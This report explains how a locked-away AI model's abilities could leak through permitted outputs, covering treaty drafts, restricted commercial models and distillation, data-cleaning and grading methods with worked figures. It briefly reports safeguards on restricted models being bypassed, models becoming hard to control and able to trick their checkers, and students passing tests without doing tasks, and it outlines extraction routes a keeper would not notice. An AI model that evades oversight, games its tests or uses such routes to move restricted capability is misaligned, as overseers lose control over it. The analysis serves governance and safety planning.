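# Capability leakage from a sealed AI model through its permitted outputs

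## What a sealed model is and how its abilities can leave it

A sealed AI model is a finished model that its keepers hold under lock and supervision while letting approved people query it for approved purposes. The lock protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Governments might seal a model that had triggered a halt on further AI training, for example because testers found it too dangerous to sell but too useful to destroy. Capability leakage is the transfer of such a model's abilities to people or other models through its outputs, without the weights leaving. It can happen because the permitted uses require the model to give answers, and someone with enough of those answers can train another model to give similar ones. No international agreement has sealed a model so far, though there are draft agreements and a few commercial arrangements that partly resemble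 sealing.

### Weights, training and running

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. To run the model, a computer splits the user's text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and uses the weights to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, a process called inference. The weights don't change during inference, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model for any purpose without asking permission.

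Training sets the values of a model's weights. A developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token in some real text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pre-training repeats this prediction and adjustment over an enormous body of general text, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers or trial and error in which the model earns a reward for passing tests. Training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

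Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the top openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

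### What to do with a model that already exists

Halting a model's training leaves the copy already on disk unchanged. Suppose inspectors see worrying abilities during a training run and order a pause. The last saved version already has those abilities and needs only a few chips to run. Someone must then decide whether to delete it, lock it away unused, or lock it away but allow some uses.

Deleting the model is the simplest option in theory, but deletion is hard to prove. Developers normally train a frontier model with many copies of the weights on different machines, and they save more copies during training. Barnett notes that even if tamper-proof logs covered all of this, someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, by reconstructing them from physical traces such as a chip's power draw. The developer could do this far more easily than an outside thief because it has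 physical access to the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A rival government that cannot confirm the deletion may well assume that a copy survives, which would give it a reason to keep a dangerous model of its own.

Locking the model away unused avoids destroying something that nobody could lawfully rebuild, but it saves little effort. For a model this dangerous, Barnett's minimum is to monitor what the developer runs and to keep watching for attempts to exfiltrate the weights. The keepers would have to do most of this work even if nobody ever queried the model, possibly for decades, and would get nothing from it in return.

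The third choice is therefore attractive. Safety research is probably the best reason to use the model. A halt is meant to give researchers time to learn how to make such systems safe, and the model that caused the halt is the best one available to study. Experiments on weaker models may not transfer. One researcher told Mills (2026), for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many current safety schemes stop working once models are smart enough to trick the people checking them.

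There are also strong arguments for using a sealed model in medicine and in defence against cyberattack, and companies already make them for models they restrict. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched its restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited software defenders who had used such models to secure critical programs, and life scientists for whom the models were producing new hypotheses. The argument from defence is hard to reject because, if attackers have or will soon have models nearly as good, sealing off the model that is best at finding software flaws helps the attackers.

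Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult and that never training one would be far easier. That seems right as advice to a government that still has the choice, but it is little help to one that has just ordered a halt because the model already exists.

### The one detailed draft agreement

The most complete text for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the inspections. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

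Their rules on training depend on three quantities of compute. The last column of the table shows how long sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would take to reach each one. That is roughly the largest cluster the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, and it cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
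| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run beforehand and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | about a week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | about ten weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | about two years |

These limits are lower than the amounts of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues were writing, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The drafters set the limits low to leave room for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute each year.

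The agreement's definitions are broad. A training run is any computational process that optimises a model's parameters (the weights and similar numbers), so the term covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as well as pre-training. Post-training means any training run after pre-training, and also any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. The definition includes existing models because the weights of many large ones are already public. Nobody can now stop people running those models, but inspectors could stop people making large changes to them. FLOP are counted as the half-precision equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to lower-precision numbers.

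For a sealed model, the lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, matters more than the ban at 10^24, because a developer could train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval and would not have to disclose that the data came from a sealed model. Above that limit, inspectors would see the training code and all the training data.

The draft would also let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director judged safe, subject to a veto by the coalition's Executive Council. A shorter treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same three numbers, but requires a two-thirds vote of the council for each exception. People would probably seek exceptions for similar purposes in a real negotiation. But the exceptions are for training runs, and do not settle who may put questions to a dangerous model that already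 exists, or how often.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their framework lets people run existing models because they consider those models not dangerous enough to matter. If someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophe just by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI development, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Such controls would be more invasive than anything in their draft, which focuses on preventing the training of such models. They add that inspectors can detect the creation of a new model much more easily than dangerous use of an existing one, and that checking use might become impossible as models improve.

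They judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That judgment now looks outdated. By November 2026, Mills was reporting, from more than two dozen sources, that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had advanced rapidly in several fields, including AI research, and had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. A halt agreed now would probably start with a model of the kind the draft sets aside.

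### Leakage, theft and misuse

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including every ability that the rules forbid anyone to use, and can run it without limit. Guards can look for this theft because it requires moving a very large file. Leakage involves no such file, and its traffic is ordinary use of the model. The people, computers and models that get the outputs (the receiving side) acquire abilities in whatever areas they asked about, usually in a weaker form.

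Leakage also differs from the misuse of a single answer. If a user talks the model into writing working attack code, the harm is in the text, and a checker who reads it may catch it. Leakage may occur even when no answer contains anything a checker would object to. Suppose a hospital has permission to ask a sealed model for diagnoses. Over a year it sends in 200,000 cases and gets back a careful explanation for each, all of them correct, harmless and within the rules. A contractor then trains a small model on the collection. The small model diagnoses nearly as well as the sealed one in the specialties those cases cover, it runs in an office, and no treaty body supervises it. That result might even be welcome for medical diagnosis, but it would not be if the explanations covered how to find flaws in software or how to design a better training run.

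The contractor's method is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A sealed model can also write or clean another model's training material, or act as a grader whose scores steer that model's training. It can also do research and hand over the findings. A cheaper way to train models might fit on a page, and anyone who reads the page can use it, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict that sort of research.

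All three routes bypass a limit on compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained under the cap. A capable sealed model is a source of both better data and better algorithms.

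### The nearest real cases

Two arrangements from 2026 come closest to sealing. In the first, a company offers a model only to selected partners. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The recipients were a group of launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This is effectively a permitted use, since it has a stated purpose and a list of approved users, and the weights stay with Anthropic.

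For two weeks in June, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut them down after officials reportedly found ways to get past the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The government then let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). This is the closest a state has come so far to deciding who may use a finished model, but it was one country's order to one company, and no inspector took charge of any weights.

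The resemblance has other limits. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, and by default Anthropic keeps data from their use for 30 days for safety monitoring. The page also describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky work, so most of what the restricted model can do is publicly available. Anthropic also charges by the token, from $40 per million tokens of output, so it earns more as more text leaves, whereas the keeper of a sealed model would want less to leave. Partner access is therefore decent evidence about how vetting and monitoring work in practice, but poor evidence about how much leaks when outputs are scarce.

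The other arrangement is to keep the model inside the laboratory. Mills found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Useful results can still leave the laboratory. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, as Mills recalls. Anyone can now learn from the proof without access to the model's weights.

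Some people want to keep frontier models inside the companies that build them and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. That would limit what outsiders get, but the company's own researchers, whose job is to build the next model, would still have full access to the current model's answers.

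## Training a new model on the sealed model's answers

AI companies routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller one that they can sell cheaply. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic treats this as normal practice and objects only when competitors do it to Claude without permission. The technique would be the same for a sealed model. The trainer would need only the sealed model's answers and another model to start from.

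### From prompts to a student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described an unusually simple recipe for turning an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length before it answers. Their teacher model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which they could access only by sending it questions, much as a user of a sealed model would.

They first chose 59,029 questions from 16 sources as prompts, mostly competition mathematics, with some science, law and logic. For each question, they collected the teacher's solution and its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer.

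They next removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, leaving 51,581. They then had two ordinary models attempt the rest and threw out any question that either could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set correct, but they kept the others because they wanted the student to learn how to work through a problem.

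The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly published Chinese model with 32 billion weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The test questions were kept out of the training data. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition with 30 problems, the student went from 8 correct answers before training to 15 after.

The keeper of a sealed model would see nothing unusual in this process, because the prompts are exam questions and everything after the second step happens on the receiving side.

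### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

How much a student learns from each answer depends on what the trainer can see. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, qᵢ is its probability, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even.

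A trainer who can see the teacher's probabilities can make the student match all of them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and this form. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L_match = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same temperature T, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Raising the temperature weakens the corrections by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores them. This matters when the trainer combines this loss with another, such as one that rewards the known correct answer. The trainer averages the loss over all positions in a text.

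More often the trainer sees only text. Then the best available target is the token that the teacher actually wrote, and the trainer makes the teacher's whole answer as likely as possible by minimising

L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the student gives that token after reading the prompt and the answer up to that point. The sum runs over every position in the answer. This is the same next-token prediction as in pre-training, with the teacher's writing in place of human writing.

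A three-word vocabulary is enough to show the difference. Suppose the prompt is "The rash began at the hairline and spread downwards, which suggests", and an untrained student gives each word a probability of one third. The last two columns of the table show how far each loss pushes the student's scores at the first step with T = 1, which is the target minus the student's current probability.

| Word | Teacher's probability | The same at T = 2 | Push from matching probabilities | Push from one written answer, "measles" |
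|---|---|---|---|---|
| measles | 0.70 | 0.56 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| rubella | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| fracture | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.33 |

Both losses push "measles" up. Training on the written answer pushes the other two words down equally, treating rubella and fracture as equally wrong. Matching the probabilities pushes "fracture" down hard but leaves "rubella" almost where it was, so the student can also learn from a single example that rubella is plausible. Trainers raise the temperature to make the unlikely words count for more, as the third column shows. With enough repetition, training on the written answer would make the student certain of measles, while matching the probabilities would stop at 70%.

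But the trainer can get the same information from many text answers. If the trainer asks the question a hundred times and the teacher picks its word afresh each time, about 70 answers will be measles, 28 rubella and 2 fracture, and the average push will be the one in the fourth column. A keeper who shows only text therefore makes the trainer collect more answers, but doesn't remove the information unless the model always gives its most likely answer.

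Hinton and colleagues showed how much a small network can learn from a large one's full probabilities, using images of handwritten digits. The large network misread 67 test images and the small one 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it misread 74. Then they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. At first it answered "3" far too rarely, but after they corrected that one bias it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3.

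This result suggests that restricting a sealed model to certain topics might not contain it, since its answers about a permitted topic might transfer ability in a forbidden one. However, the experiment used a tiny image classifier that revealed all its probabilities, and the researchers chose the size of the correction by looking at the test results. It is therefore weak evidence that written answers about tax law would transfer much ability in virology.

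### Correcting the student's own attempts

In the training described so far, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. When the student later works alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to do. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student answer the question first. The trainer then runs the teacher on that answer and compares the two models' probabilities at each token. If the student makes an early mistake, the mistake stays in the text, so the student learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue after it.

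Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FORKLEFT*, applied a version of this to a student with 4 billion weights that writes several tokens at once. They sorted the questions by which model got them right. Only the teacher was right on about 30% of the training questions, and on these the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own attempt. They reinforced the student's solution where both models were right, and skipped the question where only the student was right. The student improved on all ten of their tests, including from 72.6% to 79.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

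They also compared correcting the student's attempts with training it on fixed answers, using only the questions that the teacher alone could answer. The two methods did about equally well on most tests. Adding correction to training on fixed answers raised six of the ten scores.

The exact method needs the sealed model's probabilities on text it didn't write, which its operator has no reason to release. In a cruder version that needs only text, the trainer gives the sealed model the student's attempt and asks it to find the first mistake and continue from there. An honest user would make the same request to have work checked. Refusing such requests probably wouldn't protect much, given how well training on a fixed set of answers worked.

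### The claim that students copy only style

In early 2023, many people in the field expected distillation to eliminate closed models' lead. Small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna was one such model, and its developers estimated its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) doubted that training on a proprietary model's answers would reproduce its capabilities. They trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote which answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

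The imitators did much worse on tests with right answers. They were no better at factual knowledge, coding or problem solving than before the training, and were sometimes worse. More imitation data didn't help. They had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. Nearly all of that imitator's answers sounded authoritative. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

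Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pre-training. Their imitation data contained perhaps a thousandth as much text, which is enough to change how a model presents its knowledge but not to add much to it. Training on this data could even do harm, because a student model trained to give answers beyond its knowledge learns to make up plausible answers.

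One of the paper's own experiments suggests that training on a sealed model's answers can transfer more than tone. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of a test of factual knowledge, and trained a 13-billion-weight model on those alone. The model's score on that test rose from 20 to 27, against ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad set of conversations had lowered it to 15. A permitted use of a sealed model looks much more like the 6,000 questions than like the conversations, because it concentrates on one kind of task.

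### What reasoning models changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek also trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, using the plain text loss and no reinforcement learning. The table gives some results from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in per cent. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

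| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32-billion model with reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
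| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Style can't explain these scores, because the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a confident tone doesn't help a model find it. The largest student in the table came within about seven points of a teacher about twenty times its size.

The fifth row matters most for a sealed model. DeepSeek trained a starting model of the same size as the student with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. It scored 25 points lower than the student on AIME, so R1's answers helped the smaller model more than extensive reinforcement learning, the method that had made R1 good. The advantage isn't always so big. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's averages, 71.6 with a teacher and 58.5 without, with the 60.7 and 58.9 that the French company Mistral got from a similar comparison.

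Three things had changed since 2023: the students started out stronger, the prompts targeted hard problems with checkable answers, and the teacher's text included its reasoning as well as its conclusions. Gudibande and colleagues had already thought imitation could be highly effective for someone with a powerful base model. Their result now seems to be more about weak students and unfocused prompts than about imitation itself.

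Knowledge still transfers badly. DeepSeek's smallest student model, which has 1.5 billion weights, easily beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but got only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o got 49.9%. A model that small can apparently learn to work through a problem more easily than it can store doctoral-level chemistry.

Students may also be less faithful to the source than their scores suggest. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, on a reasoning model's summaries and labels for 401 news articles. Even without the reasoning traces, the student closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained model and the teacher. A non-reasoning teacher of the same size produced no such gain. But on short articles with little content to summarize, the reasoning model's student tended to make things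 up, scoring 55 for faithfulness against 74 for students of the other teacher. Chaganti presents this as a tendency, not a firm result, because the test had only 22 such articles.

A student model may not inherit its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose them, although Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models did learn from ChatGPT to avoid toxic text. A student learns to refuse mainly from refusals in its training data, and a sealed model that answers only permitted questions would rarely produce any.

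### What decides how much the student learns

The student's initial capability probably matters most. Gudibande and colleagues improved their imitation models far more by using a larger base model than by adding data, and DeepSeek's larger students outperformed its smaller ones on nearly every test.

A student that starts out stronger also needs fewer examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained students of several sizes on the same 1,000 examples from the *s1* experiment and compared them with DeepSeek's students, which had 800,000. On competition problems of ordinary difficulty, the student with 32 billion weights scored 87.0%, and DeepSeek's student of that size scored 91.4%. With 1.5 billion weights, the scores were 42.6% and 81.8%. On these problems, a thousand examples were enough to give the stronger student most of the benefit of the larger set, but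 not the weaker one. On the much harder AIME problems, even the stronger student was far behind, at 36.7% against 83.3%. The number of examples doesn't account for all of these gaps, because DeepSeek's students had a different teacher and at least one of them started from a model specialised in mathematics.

Selecting prompts carefully can partly make up for having few of them. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on a random thousand of their 59,000 questions instead of the selected thousand, the AIME score fell from 50.0% to 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30 than the selected thousand got and well within the noise. The random thousand still raised the score on the easier MATH500 from 84.0% to 90.6%, so someone who can't select prompts and must take whatever a permitted use yields would still gain some capability.

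The gap between student and teacher has a less obvious effect. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicted the students' losses to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, roughly its average error in predicting the next token, and L_T is the teacher's. The formula starts from the teacher's loss and adds a penalty for imperfect copying. The last bracket makes the penalty shrink as the student gets more weights (N) and trains on more tokens (D). The factors in the middle involve the teacher's loss and L̃_S, the loss the same student would reach with the same amount of ordinary training and no teacher. These factors increase the penalty as the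 teacher gets further ahead of the student. The remaining letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

Past some point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher improves, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It might seem to help the keeper of a sealed model, because that model is presumably far ahead of any model outside.

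Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists and the student's budget of data or computing is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. With enough of both, ordinary training catches up. Distillation's advantage on small budgets is a concern under a halt, because the teacher already exists and the limits on training are meant to keep everyone's budget small. The result may not carry over to a sealed model, though, because their students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for up to hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, which no sensible keeper would release.

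Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked at the gap more directly. They paired one student, with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training, with 24 teachers that varied in size and in how much text they had trained on. Among the teachers with the most training, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average score on 15 tests by 4.3%, while the one nearly five times as large raised it by only 2.8%. A teacher less than half the student's size and with less training still raised the score by 1.3%, provided that the student learned mostly from the real text and only a little from the teacher.

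These effects are small, and they appeared in students that were learning general text from scratch. Post-training looks different. DeepSeek's smallest student learned a great deal from a teacher more than 400 times its size, and in the *FORKLEFT* experiments the gains rose steadily with the strength of the teacher. A trainer who does run into the capacity gap can distil in stages, using a larger student to teach a smaller one. Chaganti's teacher, for instance, was itself one of DeepSeek's students. The gap is therefore a weak defence. Lu and Liu's result is more encouraging for the keeper, because it shows that ordinary models can be useful teachers too, so a student could have got some of what it gains from a sealed model elsewhere.

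### New ability and ability the student already had

When a student improves, it may have gained a new ability or learned to use one it already had. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest the second explanation for their result, in which pre-training had already exposed the student to vast amounts of reasoning and the thousand examples only activated that ability.

Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes an existing ability more reliable, the original model should catch up with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports such a test, with up to 256 attempts per problem, on DeepSeek's student with 7 billion weights and the model it started from. The student stayed well ahead at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning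 on the same starting model did not comparably extend the range of problems it could solve. The paper concludes that the teacher had given the student new patterns of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) instead attributes the wider reach of DeepSeek's student to new knowledge rather than new ways of reasoning. The experiment compared the original model and the student with a third model, trained only on the teacher's answers to questions the original could already get right at least some of the time. This third model could copy the teacher's way of reasoning but had little chance to pick up new facts. Both papers found that DeepSeek's student made real gains, though their evidence comes from a few models and mostly from mathematics.

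It also matters whether the outside developer's model could have reached the same ability without a teacher, and researchers still disagree about this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites analyses in which reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more often, and others in which longer, carefully controlled training enables it to solve new problems. If such training can add new abilities, a sealed model's answers mainly save the developer time and computing. If reinforcement learning mostly reinforces existing solutions, those answers may be the only way to get some abilities into a small model.

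The keeper has to worry about both kinds of improvement, but they require very different amounts of text. A student can gain new knowledge only if it is in the answers, so it learns only in the areas users ask about, and only as fast as the answers come out. Bringing out an ability the student already has might take a thousand well-chosen answers, which a single approved user could collect during ordinary work. The student can start as a model that anyone can download, so sealing a model protects least in the areas where public models are already nearly as capable.

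## Using the sealed model to make, clean and grade training data

A sealed model can help improve another model even if the other model never copies its answers. Developers already use their best models to prepare training data for their next models and to grade those models' attempts. An approved user could ask a sealed model for the same help, and many requests would look like routine office work, such as proofreading a dataset.

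*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how Chinese companies use American models in this way. It lists four methods: generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes), extracting reasoning traces, cleaning data, and reward modelling (grading). Only training on reasoning traces necessarily involves direct imitation. The table separates grading by the sealed model from grading with tests it has written, because the model must see every attempt it grades, whereas a test has to leave the model only once.

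| Product | What goes in | What the sealed model does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and practice environments | A description of a skill, some examples | Writes tasks of a chosen difficulty | Tasks, with or without answers |
| Cleaned data | An existing dataset | Looks for duplicates, errors and junk | A keep-or-drop mark for each item, or corrections |
| Grades | A problem and the student's attempts | Scores the attempts or puts them in order | A score or rank for each attempt |
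| Tests | A description of a task | Writes a program that checks attempts | A program that can check any number of attempts |

A practice environment is software the student can act in, such as a small program with a planted flaw and the tools to run it. The trainer has the student try each task and keeps the tasks it sometimes solves. The student then learns from its own successes, so the sealed model never has to supply a solution. New problems add little in school mathematics, where public problems are plentiful and training doesn't need many. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) matched the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics with only tens of problems. New problems are more useful in fields with few public exercises, which probably include the fields that led governments to seal the model.

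Cleaning training data takes very little output, whether it means removing junk before pre-training or finding subtle mistakes in worked solutions. In the *s1* experiment, training on a thousand carefully selected questions worked better than training on a random thousand. Marking each of the 59,029 candidates as keep or drop would take one bit per question, or about seven kilobytes in total. Simple rules and ordinary models made that selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much a sealed model would add.

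Grading needs a strong model only when the task is hard to check. CNAS contrasts verifying that 1 + 2 = 3 with judging whether a whole codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature still working. When tests can check the work, the receiving side can score millions of attempts without querying the sealed model again. But a student model that passes the tests without doing the task gets the same reward as one that does it.

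Nobody has properly measured how much these products help a leading model. As CNAS explains, doing so would require training the same model twice, once with the other model's outputs and once without, and such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence about what grades can do in general is much better.

### How a grade changes the student

Reinforcement learning uses grades to make the student's better attempts more likely. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's score with the rest:

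Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Aᵢ, called the advantage, is the training signal. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each step, the trainer moves the weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log q(yᵢₜ | x, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to token t of its own attempt i at problem x, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises the expression after it fastest. This resembles training on a teacher's text, except that the student wrote the text and a negative advantage makes an attempt less likely. With eight attempts, the signals are:

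| Passes out of eight | Signal for each pass | Signal for each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a strong push. If all eight attempts get the same score, the student learns nothing from that problem.

### Ten kilobytes of pass or fail

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 hard problems and no answer key. The student model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the sealed model returns only pass or fail for each attempt. Its output totals 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, about the size of a few pages of plain text. A cap on the sealed model's output would hardly limit this use, because nearly all the data flows into the model as attempts for it to grade.

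The useful information may be even less. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that k attempts at a problem yield at most k·H(R) useful bits, where H(R) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the grade. H(R) reaches one bit only when passes and fails are equally likely. If one attempt in eight passes, H(R) is 0.54 bits, and the 80,000 grades carry about 5.4 kilobytes.

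One of their experiments comes close to this example. They trained a student model with 7.6 billion weights on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and three passes through the set, for a total of about 205,000 grades, or 26 kilobytes. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an add-on of about 100,000 numbers. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 54.6%, and an add-on of 13 numbers reached 50.1%. Their grader compared answers with a key, so it made fewer mistakes than a model would. The student's family of models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training.

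A little data can improve the student a lot because the student has already written both good and bad solutions, and the grades only pick out the good ones. Akgül and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the preferred next token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second. When they made the original model use the trained model's choices at only those positions, it scored exactly as well as the trained model.

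Pass-or-fail grades can therefore train a student model to do reliably what it already does occasionally. They can't give it a fact it lacks or show where an attempt went wrong. Longer training might build new abilities, but it too needs some successful attempts to start from.

### When the student never succeeds

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, so every attempt failed and none was better than the others. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same result for four training methods on a task the starting model never solved. All four worked when the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

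In the example with 10,000 problems, a student that succeeds 20% of the time passes at least once on about 8,300 of them. At a 1% success rate, that falls to about 770, and at 0.1%, to about 80. Punishing the failures doesn't make up for the missing passes, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can make a model worse.

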